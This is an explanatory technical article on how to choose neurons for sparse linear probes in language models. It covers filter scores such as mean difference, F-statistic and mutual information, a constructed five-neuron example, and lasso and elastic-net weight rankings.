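# Neuron Selection Algorithms for Sparse Probing

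## Why choosing the neurons for a sparse probe is hard

Sparse probing is a technique for locating information inside a neural network. A researcher picks a concept people can recognise in a text, such as "this passage is in French" or "this verb is in the past tense", and trains a very small classifier to detect it from a handful of the network's internal values. If the classifier also works on texts outside its training set, those few values carry information about the concept. Modern language models have thousands of candidate values in every layer, so the researcher has to choose which ones to use before training the classifier.

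### Activations, neurons and probes

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. They differ for each token of each text, while the network's weights stay fixed after training.

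The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer vector. It then applies a function such as GELU to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the original length. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. In Pythia 6.9B, a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, the incoming vector has 4,096 entries and the longer one has 16,384.

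A neuron is one coordinate of an activation vector, but researchers differ on which vector they mean. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trains sparse probes on seven Pythia models and uses "neuron" only for an entry of the longer MLP vector just after GELU. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) and *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) work mainly with multilingual BERT, an older Google model that represents each word by 768 numbers at every layer. Their neurons are those 768 coordinates of a layer's output. Both uses persist. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) probes MLP neurons in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, while *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) probes BERT's output coordinates.

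The difference matters because a coordinate is only worth studying by itself if something ties information to it. We can rotate the axes of an activation vector, so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, and then undo the rotation inside the next matrix. If only matrix multiplications lie in between, the network computes exactly what it did before, and nothing in its architecture favours one set of axes over another. This doesn't work with GELU in between, because GELU acts on each coordinate separately. According to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), with functions of this kind we can only reorder the coordinates (and, for ReLU, rescale them) without changing what the network computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a "privileged basis". Such a basis makes features more likely to line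 up with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and the same paper finds that they often don't.

Some experiments support the incentive. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) measured how well single neurons in image classifiers match human concepts, before and after randomly rotating the axes. Rotation did not worsen the match in two networks with no activation function after the layer studied, whereas earlier work on AlexNet, which has an activation function there, found that rotation did worsen it. In language models, Gurnee and colleagues found that the 50 best single neurons in early layers of Pythia 1B detected compound words such as "social security" better than the 50 best directions from random mixtures of the same activations. However, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) finds that networks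 trained from different starting points do not develop matching neurons, so a list of useful neurons from one model does not help with another.

The architectural argument is weaker for BERT's output coordinates, but they are not entirely arbitrary. BERT applies layer normalisation to each layer's output, and *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* reports that this operation also breaks the rotational symmetry, though in a different way. In practice, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues could largely separate English past from present tense with two of the 768 coordinates.

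The classifier itself is simple. A linear probe takes an activation vector x, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total u = w·x + b is above zero. Logistic regression is the usual way of finding the weights. It converts u into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and looks for the weights with the lowest total loss over the labelled examples, where each example contributes

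log(1 + e^(−yu)), with y = +1 if the concept is present and y = −1 if it is absent.

For a total of u = 3, the loss is about 0.05 when the right answer is yes and about 3.05 when it is no, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k non-zero weights, so it uses at most k neurons.

### The k-sparse problem

Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2017), in *Sparse Classification*, state the task of finding the best such probe as an optimisation problem:

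minimise Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, w·xᵢ + b) over w and b, subject to ‖w‖₀ ≤ k.

Here ℓ is the loss for one example and ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. Practical versions usually add a small penalty on the squared weights to keep the solution stable.

Training a probe without the sparsity constraint is easy because the logistic loss is convex, so standard software can find its minimum without getting stuck in a worse local minimum. Training is also easy once the k neurons have been chosen, because it is then an ordinary logistic regression on k inputs. Choosing the neurons is hard because there are so many combinations. One layer of Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 MLP neurons, which form 134,209,536 pairs. If a computer could train and score a probe in a millisecond, trying every pair for one concept in one layer would take about 37 hours, and trying all of the roughly 733 billion triples would take 23 years.

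A better search algorithm cannot remove this obstacle in general. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Accepting an approximate answer does not necessarily help. *Variable Selection is Hard* (Foster, Karloff and Thaler, 2014) shows this for the related problem of sparse linear regression. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximate fit, even when an exact fit with k variables exists and the algorithm may use considerably more than k.

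These results describe the worst case, and a language model's activations may be easier to handle. In *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization*, a survey of problems of this kind, Tillmann, Bienstock and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers dismiss exact methods too readily, and that solvers that exploit a problem's structure can find provably good or optimal answers on large real datasets.

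The survey also gives a small example of how limiting a probe to k neurons differs from penalizing each neuron it uses. The squared error is 1 with no variables, 0.8 with the best single variable, and 0 with two variables. Suppose each variable adds a penalty p to the error. One variable then beats none only if p is below 0.2, and beats two only if p is above 0.8. No value of p meets both conditions, so the penalty never selects the one-variable answer, which is the correct one for k = 1.

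Many methods simplify the problem further by ranking all neurons by importance and taking the top k. This produces nested sets, in which the top two neurons always include the top one, but the best pair need not contain the best single neuron. Antverg and Belinkov point out that BERT's 768 coordinates have 768! possible orderings, and that finding an optimal one is also NP-hard.

The choice of neurons matters most when k is very small, which is also when a probe could help researchers learn about individual neurons. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study of hallucination detection from MLP neurons, compared selected neurons with 250 random sets of the same size from the same layers, for sizes from 4 to 256. The selected neurons beat the random average up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model and, slightly, up to 128 in a Llama model. Random sets of a few hundred neurons recovered much of the signal.

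### Selection and refitting

Most studies first select k neurons and then refit, training a new probe on those neurons alone. Gurnee and colleagues retrain a logistic regression after every selection method they test, so that the comparison depends on the neurons each method chose and not on any weights it learned. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses the same two steps on 113 classification tasks, with k from 1 to 32. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) applies them to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that represent activations using a larger set of mostly inactive features.

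Antverg and Belinkov explain that, without the split, a single accuracy figure for a method and its own probe mixes the quality of the chosen neurons with the quality of the classifier. A strong classifier can score well on badly chosen neurons, and a weak one can score poorly on good neurons.

Selection methods fall into a few families. Filters score each neuron by itself, for example by the gap between its average activations in the two classes. Weight-based methods train one probe on all neurons, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and keep the neurons with the largest weights. Greedy methods build a set by adding whichever neuron helps most at each step, and pruning methods start from many neurons and repeatedly discard the weakest. Exact methods use a mixed-integer solver that can prove its set of k neurons is optimal. Bayesian probes are trained once and can then score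 any subset of neurons. No family is an obvious default. When *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared a weight-based method with the class-average filter on correlated concepts, the weight-based method did better at small k and the filter generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10.

### Measuring how good a probe is

Accuracy, the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly, is misleading when one class is much larger than the other. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got slightly over 65% on Latin, averaged over grammatical attributes, but always guessing the most common value also gets 65%.

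The F1 score concentrates on the positive class. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right, recall is the share of true cases that it finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If 100 of 1,000 tokens are positive and a probe labels 150 tokens positive, 90 of them correctly, its accuracy is 93%, compared with 90% for a probe that labels every token negative. The first probe's precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is 0.72. Gurnee and colleagues use F1 as their main measure but also look at precision and recall separately, because high recall with low precision suggests that the neurons also respond to unrelated things or to a broader concept than the label.

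Mutual information measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. It equals the label's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the activations are known. For a balanced yes-or-no label, which has an entropy of one bit, the maximum is one bit. Nobody can compute the remaining entropy exactly for high-dimensional activations, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use the probe's predictions to get an upper bound on it. Their estimate of mutual information is therefore a lower bound, and a poor probe makes it lower. For Latin the estimate was roughly zero, which is less misleading than the 65% figure.

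A high score can also come from memorisation. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained the probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random labels. On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

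*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity on the grounds that the ideal model for a control task is a pure memoriser, and that the task may be too trivial to resemble natural language. The measure is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as the standard baseline for probe accuracy. Selectivity is best taken as a warning about the classifier, because it measures what a probe could memorise but doesn't show what the probe did on the real task.

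### A constructed example with five neurons

Nobody knows the best subset of real neurons in advance, so the following example is invented to make the best subset known for every k. Two classes are equally common, and five neurons, A to E, have Gaussian (bell-shaped) activations in each class, with the same spread and correlations in both.

| Neuron | Difference between class means | Standard deviation within a class | Correlation within a class |
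|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | none |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | +0.9 with C |
| C | 1.4 | 1 | +0.9 with B |
| D | 1 | 1 | −0.6 with E |
| E | 1 | 1 | −0.6 with D |

Real neurons' activations are less regular than Gaussian ones. After GELU, for example, many cluster near zero. But five neurons have only 31 non-empty subsets, and if the classes are Gaussian, a short formula gives the best accuracy a linear probe can reach on each subset.

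For a subset S, let δ be the vector of mean differences and Σ the covariance matrix within a class. The squared separation is

Δ² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ.

With the weights w = Σ⁻¹δ, the class averages of the probe's total u differ by wᵀδ = Δ², and u has variance wᵀΣw = Δ² within each class. The averages are therefore Δ²/Δ = Δ standard deviations apart, which is the largest separation any weights can give. The best cut-off is halfway between them, so the probe misclassifies an example only if its u lies more than Δ/2 standard deviations from its own class average, towards the other class. The accuracy is therefore Φ(Δ/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

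For two neurons with standard deviation 1, mean differences a and b, and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

Δ² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²).

If ρ is zero, the squared separations of the two neurons add up. Otherwise, a neuron's value generally depends on which other neuron is in the set, and scoring each neuron separately cannot capture that.

Neuron B has a mean difference of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its separation is 1.5 and its squared separation is 2.25. A probe that uses only B can reach an accuracy of at most Φ(0.75), or 77.3%.

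## Scoring neurons one at a time by mean difference, correlation or mutual information

A filter scores each neuron separately by comparing its activations on examples with and without the concept. The researcher then sorts the neurons by score and fits a probe on the top k. A layer of 16,384 neurons needs only 16,384 scores and one sort, which is far less work than searching through all pairs. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) argue in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* that scoring variables separately introduces bias, but that the results may vary much less from one sample to another than those of a search over subsets, which makes a filter less prone to overfitting.

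### The gap between class averages

The simplest score for neuron j is its average activation on the positive examples P minus its average on the negative examples N:

sⱼ = (1/|P|) Σ_{i∈P} xᵢⱼ − (1/|N|) Σ_{i∈N} xᵢⱼ.

Gurnee and colleagues test this mean-difference ranking as a selection method and also use it to filter neurons before running the other methods. In all their experiments, they keep at most the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, because the slower methods would take too long on every neuron. That is half of a layer in Pythia 70M and one-sixteenth of a layer in Pythia 6.9B. The other scores in their study therefore only rank neurons that already have a fairly large mean difference.

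Many grammatical attributes have more than two values. For these, Antverg and Belinkov introduced Probeless, which computes a neuron's average activation qⱼ(z) for each value z of the label and adds up the absolute differences over all pairs of values:

sⱼ = Σ_{z,z′} |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|.

With a binary label, this method ranks neurons in the same order as the absolute mean difference. It needs only averaging and sorting. Because it trains no classifier, a classifier's weaknesses cannot distort the ranking. In intervention experiments, the neurons it selected also affected BERT's own predictions more than those selected by two probe-based rankings.

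When a label has three values, the sum of the differences is always twice the distance between the highest and lowest averages, so the middle average has no effect. For example, a neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 3 has differences of 0, 3 and 3, while one with averages of 0, 1.5 and 3 has differences of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Both sums are 6. Probeless also ignores how common each value is. An average over 30 words counts as much as one over 3,000, although the smaller sample's average is far noisier.

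A more serious weakness is that the raw gap depends on the neuron's scale. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten raises its score tenfold but makes the neuron no more useful, because a linear probe can divide the weight by ten and make the same predictions. With ReLU activations, a neuron's scale is arbitrary.

Rare, very large activations can also make mean difference rank a less accurate neuron above a more accurate one. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 100 on 2% of positive examples and 0 on all other examples. Its mean difference is 2, which is larger than neuron B's 1.5 in the running example. But on balanced classes, a probe that uses only this neuron is 51% accurate, while one that uses only neuron B is 77.3% accurate.

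### Whether to keep the sign

Published definitions differ on whether a negative gap counts. The main text of the Pythia study describes the score as the absolute difference between class means, but its appendix gives the signed formula above and selects the neurons with the highest scores. Probeless has also been defined both ways. Antverg and Belinkov take absolute values, while Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, restate the method for a binary concept as a signed difference of averages.

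Whether the score is signed matters for neurons that are less active when the concept is present. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on French passages and 2.2 on passages in other languages. Its unsigned score is 2, which might put it near the top of the ranking, but its signed score is −2, which puts it near the bottom. Yet a linear probe can use this neuron just as well as one with the opposite pattern by giving it a negative weight.

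A signed score is reasonable if the researcher wants neurons that fire for the concept, which is how Gurnee and colleagues describe their aim. But it excludes neurons that would be useful for building the most accurate k-sparse probe. It also depends on an arbitrary choice when neither class is naturally the positive one. If the label is past versus present tense, for example, swapping the classes reverses the signed ranking but doesn't change the unsigned one. Reproducing a mean-difference ranking therefore requires knowing which version the code computes.

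### Correlation, t and F

The usual remedy for the scale problem is to compare the gap with the neuron's spread. The Pearson correlation between a neuron's activations x and the label y, coded as +1 and −1, is

r = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ),

where x̄ and ȳ are averages over all n examples. It lies between −1 and 1, and rescaling the neuron by a positive factor leaves it unchanged.

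The F-statistic from a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which Gurnee and colleagues also test, looks like a different measure. It splits the neuron's total squared variation around its overall average, SST, into a part between the classes, SSB, and a part within them, SSW. With two classes,

F = SSB / ( SSW / (n − 2) ).

For a binary label, F and the correlation give the same ranking. The square of r is the share of the neuron's variation that a straight-line fit to the label explains. A label with only two values lets the best line pass exactly through both class averages, so the line explains all the variation between the classes and none of the variation within them. Hence r² = SSB/SST and 1 − r² = SSW/SST, and dividing one by the other gives

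F = (n − 2) r² / (1 − r²).

Every neuron has the same n, and the right-hand side rises with r², so sorting by F is the same as sorting by the absolute value of r. The ordinary two-sample t-statistic adds nothing new either, since its square equals F. Written in terms of the gap between the class averages, all three reduce to

F = (n₊n₋/n) · (gap / s)²,

where n₊ and n₋ are the class sizes and s is the standard deviation within the classes, pooled over both. The first factor is again the same for every neuron. Ranking by any of these scores therefore means ranking by the size of the gap in units of the neuron's own spread, which in the running example is the neuron's separation.

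F ignores the sign of the correlation, so it ranks neurons in the same order as r only if the researcher takes the absolute value of r or if all the correlations are positive. For this reason, the documentation for *f_regression*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, recommends F over r for finding potentially useful inputs to a classifier. Guyon and Elisseeff mention that ranking by signed r puts positively correlated variables at the top and negatively correlated ones at the bottom, so a researcher can take a chosen proportion from each end.

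The F and t statistics also come with p-values, but these need care when there are thousands of neurons. If none of 16,384 neurons were related to the concept, about 819 would pass a test at the 5% level.

Dividing by the spread makes the score depend on how the researcher prepares the data. To identify languages, Gurnee and colleagues average each neuron's activations over a passage before probing. Averaging leaves the gap between the classes roughly unchanged but partly cancels fluctuations from token to token, so F increases, especially for neurons that fluctuate a lot within a passage. Switching from tokens to passages can therefore change the ranking by F even if it barely changes the ranking by raw gap.

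With more than two label values, F and Probeless can rank neurons differently even when the neurons have the same spread. F uses the squared distance of each class average from the overall average, weighted by class size. If three values are equally common, these squared distances add up to 6 for the earlier neuron with averages of 0, 0 and 3, and to 4.5 for the one with averages of 0, 1.5 and 3. F therefore gives a higher score to the first neuron, which clearly separates one value from the other two, while Probeless gives both the same score.

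In one situation, ranking by F is exactly right. If neurons are uncorrelated within each class, the covariance matrix Σ is diagonal and the squared separation of a set is the sum of its members' squared separations:

Δ² = Σⱼ (δⱼ/σⱼ)².

The k neurons with the highest F are then the best k, because they have the largest individual terms. Guyon and Elisseeff note the corresponding result for Fisher's criterion, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. But real neurons are often correlated.

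### Mutual information

All the scores so far compare averages, so they miss a neuron that responds to the concept without changing its average. For example, a neuron's activation might always be 3 when the concept is absent, and either 0 or 6, equally often, when it is present. The average is 3 in both classes, so the mean difference, r and F are all zero, apart from sampling noise. But the activation determines the label, so the mutual information between them is one bit if the two classes are equally common.

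For a continuous activation x and a label y, the definition is

I = Σ_y ∫ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx.

Mutual information is zero only if x and y are independent, and it responds to any difference between the two classes' distributions, including a difference in spread. The scikit-learn example *Comparison of F-test and mutual information* shows how much the two methods' scores can differ. Its target is x₁ + sin(6πx₂) plus a little noise. When each method's scores are divided by their maximum, the F-test gives x₁ a score of 1.00 and x₂ a score of 0.28, while mutual information gives x₁ 0.36 and x₂ 1.00. The F-test scores x₂ low because it measures linear dependence, and a straight line fits the repeated rise and fall of the sine wave poorly.

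The densities in the mutual information formula are unknown. One can estimate them by sorting activations into bins and counting, but the result depends heavily on the bin size. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested binning on two artificial distributions with known mutual information. With 10,000 data points, the best bins held about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for the other, and simple statistics of the data did not predict the best size.

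Ross's alternative, which Gurnee and colleagues use, relies on distances between neighbouring points. It takes each example i in turn:

1. Among the nᵢ examples with the same label as i, find the one whose activation is the k-th closest to that of i. (This k is a setting of the estimator and has nothing to do with the number of neurons in the probe.)
2. Count how many examples with any label lie within that distance, including the k-th neighbour itself. Call this mᵢ.
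3. Compute ψ(n) − ψ(nᵢ) + ψ(k) − ψ(mᵢ), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers.

The estimate is the average over all examples. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, half of them positive, and k = 3, the default in scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*. If an example's three closest neighbours all share its label, mᵢ = 3 and the example contributes about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, or one bit. If the labels are mixed, about six examples lie within the distance, and the contribution is −0.09, close to zero. A single example can contribute a negative number, but the true mutual information is never negative.

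Activations that repeat exactly are a problem for nearest-neighbour estimators of mutual information. ReLU neurons output exactly zero on many tokens, and very small GELU outputs can round to zero too. *A New Mutual Information Estimator for Continuous Censored Variables* explains that when several observations are equal, the distance to the k-th neighbour can be zero, which causes estimation problems. Some later versions of the estimator let k vary for such points.

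Mutual information can also select a neuron that a linear probe trained in the usual way cannot use on its own. Suppose we refit a logistic regression on the neuron that is at 0 or 6 for the concept and at 3 otherwise. The data are symmetric around 3, so weights of w and −w, each with a suitable constant, have the same loss. The loss is convex, so it is lowest halfway between them, at a weight of zero, and the probe does no better than guessing. Mutual information would rank this neuron first, which would suit a probe that can combine two cut-offs, such as a small decision tree.

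This limits how much mutual information could help in the Pythia study, where it scored slightly below the plain mean difference for probes using two or more neurons. The study's initial filtering limits the benefit further, because a neuron with no mean difference is unlikely to be among the 1,024 that remain.

### Overlap between firing and the concept

Another filter ignores how strongly a neuron fires and only asks whether its activation exceeds a threshold. Fan and colleagues take it from Mu and Andreas, who used it to explain neurons in image classifiers. They mark each token on which the neuron's activation exceeds a threshold δ, set at a percentile of the activations, and each token that belongs to the concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

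IoU = (tokens with both marks) / (tokens with at least one mark).

If we treat a thresholded neuron as a classifier, its IoU can be computed from its F1. The intersection contains the true positives, and the union adds the false positives and false negatives, so IoU = F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.72, for example, corresponds to an IoU of 0.56. The two measures therefore always rank neurons in the same order at a given threshold.

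Fan and colleagues warn that IoU may select neurons that stay above the threshold regardless of the concept. On balanced data, a neuron that is always above the threshold has an IoU of 0.5, because it covers every positive example and every negative one. A neuron that fires on 45% of the positive examples and no negative ones has an IoU of only 0.45, although it is more informative. Setting each neuron's threshold at the same percentile of its own activations avoids this extreme case, because every neuron then fires on the same share of tokens. The choice of score has a large effect in practice. In BERT, Probeless and IoU shared at most 30% of their top neurons for part-of-speech tags.

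### Choosing two neurons in the running example

The five constructed neurons have the following scores. The F values are for 1,000 examples, and the mutual information is calculated directly from the Gaussian distributions, so it has no estimation error.

| Neuron | Mean difference | Correlation r | F | Mutual information (bits) | Best accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.35 | 140 | 0.09 | 64.6% |
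| B | 1.5 | 0.60 | 561 | 0.32 | 77.3% |
| C | 1.4 | 0.57 | 489 | 0.29 | 75.8% |
| D | 1 | 0.45 | 250 | 0.16 | 69.1% |
| E | 1 | 0.45 | 250 | 0.16 | 69.1% |

Mutual information ranks the neurons in the same order as r and F here because each neuron's activations are Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, so the separation between the classes determines all three scores.

For k = 2, the raw mean difference selects A and B. They are uncorrelated, so their squared separations add up to 0.5625 + 2.25 = 2.8125, and the best accuracy is 79.9%. Correlation, F and mutual information all select B and C, for which

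Δ² = (1.5² + 1.4² − 2 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 1.4) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.43 / 0.19 ≈ 2.26,

and the best accuracy is 77.4%. The better scores for single neurons thus lead to the worse pair.

The raw score does better here by luck. A is the weakest of the five neurons on its own, and it ranks first only because its activations are large. If we divided them by four, its mean difference would fall to 0.75 and the raw ranking would also choose B and C. The sign can also change the choice. If B switched off for the concept instead of on, a signed mean difference would place it last and select A and C, which reach at most 78.6% accuracy.

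B and C are a poor pair because they are redundant. Adding C to B raises the accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, since the random fluctuations that make B misleading on an example usually affect C in the same way. Two neurons with similar scores are not necessarily redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff give an example with two variables that each have a separation of 2 and fluctuate independently within each class. Together their separation is 2√2, which raises the best accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1%. If B and C fluctuated independently, they would reach 84.8% as a pair, but every number in their rows of the table would stay the same. A filter cannot distinguish the two situations because it scores each neuron separately.

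Filters also miss neurons that are much more useful together than separately. D and E are the best of the ten possible pairs, with an accuracy of 86.8%, but no score in the table ranks either of them in the top two. Their fluctuations have a correlation of −0.6, so when D is too high by chance, E tends to be too low, and adding them cancels much of the noise. The sum has a mean difference of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.2 = 0.8, which gives a separation of about 2.24, while neither neuron alone has a separation above 1.

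A neuron can be useful even when every filter scores it at zero. Suppose a neuron has the same distribution in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1, and its fluctuations have a correlation of 0.9 with those of B. Its mutual information with the label is zero, so a more sensitive one-neuron score would not detect its value. But its activation can be used to estimate how much of B's activation on a given example is noise, and subtracting that noise raises the best accuracy from 77.3% for B alone to 95.7% for the pair.

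These failures also affect methods that use a filter only as a first step. Keeping the three neurons with the highest mean difference, or the three with the highest F, would discard at least one of D and E, so no later search could find the best pair.

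## Reading the choice off the weights of an L1 or elastic-net probe

Weight-based methods train a single linear probe on all the neurons and rank them by their weights, so the ranking accounts for how their activations vary together. This takes far less computation than searching through subsets, but the ranking also depends on the penalty that keeps the weights small.

### Why an L1 penalty sets weights to exactly zero

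The probe minimises the logistic loss plus two penalty terms:

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢuᵢ)) + λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ², with uᵢ = w·xᵢ + b.

The researcher chooses λ₁ and λ₂. If only λ₁ is nonzero, the penalty is the L1 penalty, or lasso, which Tibshirani introduced for linear regression in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). If only λ₂ is nonzero, it is the L2, or ridge, penalty. If both are nonzero, it is the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (2005).

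The case of two weights shows why L1 often sets weights to exactly zero and L2 rarely does. Penalising the weights is equivalent to limiting them to a region around zero. The L1 region, |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ t, is a diamond with its corners on the axes, and the L2 region, w₁² + w₂² ≤ t, is a disc. The loss has its minimum outside the region, and its contours of equal loss are ovals around that minimum. The best permitted weights are at the point where the smallest oval to reach the region touches it. With a diamond, this point is often a corner, where one weight is exactly zero. A disc has no corners, so a weight is zero there only by coincidence. The elastic net's region has curved sides but keeps the corners, so it also produces zeros.

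The slope of each penalty also leads to this conclusion. Moving a weight away from zero increases the L1 penalty at a rate of λ₁, however small the weight is. If the loss falls more slowly than that, the weight stays at zero. The L2 penalty has zero slope at zero, so even a slightly useful neuron gets some weight.

Zou and Hastie give exact formulas for linear regression with uncorrelated, standardised inputs. The lasso moves each weight towards zero by λ₁/2 and stops at zero, whereas ridge divides each weight by 1 + λ₂. If the unpenalised weights are 2 and 0.3, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 1, the lasso gives 1.5 and 0, ridge gives 1 and 0.15, and the combined penalty gives 0.75 and 0. Zou and Hastie then multiply the combined weights by 1 + λ₂ to undo some of the shrinkage, but this doesn't change how the weights rank.

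### Correlated neurons

L1 and L2 penalties differ in how they split weight between duplicate neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and their probe weights must sum to 2. The L1 penalty is the same for weights of 2 and 0 as for weights of 1 and 1, so the lasso has no unique solution. The L2 penalty is 4 for the uneven split and 2 for the even one, so both neurons get the same weight.

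Zou and Hastie call this the grouping effect and extend it to neurons that are only similar. For linear regression with standardised inputs, if the elastic net gives inputs i and j weights of the same sign, then

|wᵢ − wⱼ| ≤ (Σ|y| / λ₂) · √(2(1 − ρ)),

where Σ|y| is the sum of the absolute values of the targets and ρ is the correlation between the two inputs. The square root is 0.45 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99. The lasso has no such bound and tends to keep one member of a correlated group and drop the others. It also selects at most as many variables as there are examples, a limit the elastic net removes.

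Grouping helps researchers find which neurons carry a concept, because it shows that several neurons carry similar information. But it can be a drawback when they want the most accurate probe with k neurons, since near-duplicates use up places in the set.

Correlation can also lead the lasso to select neurons that have no role at all. In *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, Zhao and Yu (2006) assume that a few variables truly determine the target in a linear regression and ask when the lasso recovers exactly those variables, given enough data. Their answer is the irrepresentable condition:

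|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β)| < 1 for every irrelevant variable.

C₁₁ contains the correlations among the true variables, C₂₁ contains the correlations between the irrelevant and true variables, and β contains the true weights. To check the condition for one irrelevant variable, we predict it from the true variables by linear regression and add up the coefficients, reversing the sign of any whose variable has a negative true weight. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

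For example, suppose the target is the sum of two uncorrelated neurons, and an irrelevant third neuron has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. Regressing the third neuron on the two true ones gives coefficients of 0.6 each, which add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. A weight of 1 on the third neuron can stand in for weights of 0.6 on both true ones, at a penalty of 1 instead of 1.2. The third neuron also has a correlation of 0.85 with the target, compared with 0.71 for each true neuron, so the lasso selects it first. With correlations of 0.4, the total would be 0.8 and the condition would hold.

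A strict version of the condition is sufficient, and a slightly looser version is necessary. If the condition holds and the true weights are not too small, the lasso can find the right variables even when the candidates far outnumber the examples. Neither more data nor a different λ₁ will help if it fails. Researchers can't check the condition for a language model because they would need to know the true neurons, and a concept may not depend on a small set of neurons at all.

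### Elastic-net ranking on grammatical tags

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) used the elastic net to rank neurons, a method they called Linguistic Correlation Analysis. They studied translation models and language models built from LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that was common before transformers. Their probes predicted tags for each word, such as its part of speech, and had a separate set of weights for each tag.

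They chose the penalties by hand after trying a grid of values for English part-of-speech tagging. Accuracy was 94.0% with no penalty and 93.4% with λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.00001, the values they used in every experiment. Raising λ₁ to 0.01 reduced accuracy to 47.7%, while raising λ₂ to 0.01 reduced it only to 91.0%.

The remaining step is to turn many sets of weights into one ranking:

1. For each tag, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
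2. Take the top neurons that together account for a small percentage of the tag's total absolute weight, or weight mass.
3. Merge the neurons from all the tags and add any new ones to the ranking.
4. Increase the percentage and repeat until the ranking contains every neuron.

Using shares prevents a tag with large weights from dominating the ranking. But a tag whose weight is spread over many neurons contributes more of them at each step. At 25% of the weight mass, nouns, verbs and adjectives each needed several dozen neurons, while the names of months needed only a couple.

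Dalvi and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. In one test, they kept the trained probe and set all activations to zero except those of the top or bottom 10% of neurons. On English part-of-speech tags in the translation model, accuracy was 69.8% with the top neurons and 15.8% with the bottom ones. In the other, they retrained the probe on each group, and the gap was much smaller, with accuracies of 89.1% and 80.6%.

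The first test exaggerates the quality of the ranking. The bottom neurons have the smallest weights by definition, so a probe that receives only their activations has almost no signal to predict from. Retraining reduces the gap from 54 points to 8.5, which shows that the bottom neurons also carry much of the information. Even the top group's 89.1% is below the 91.6% from giving every word its most frequent tag.

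Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the ranking to BERT, XLNet (another transformer), ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. They joined the activations from all layers into one long vector, with 9,984 neurons for BERT. They also replaced the manual choice of penalties with a search that maximises

S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_penalised).

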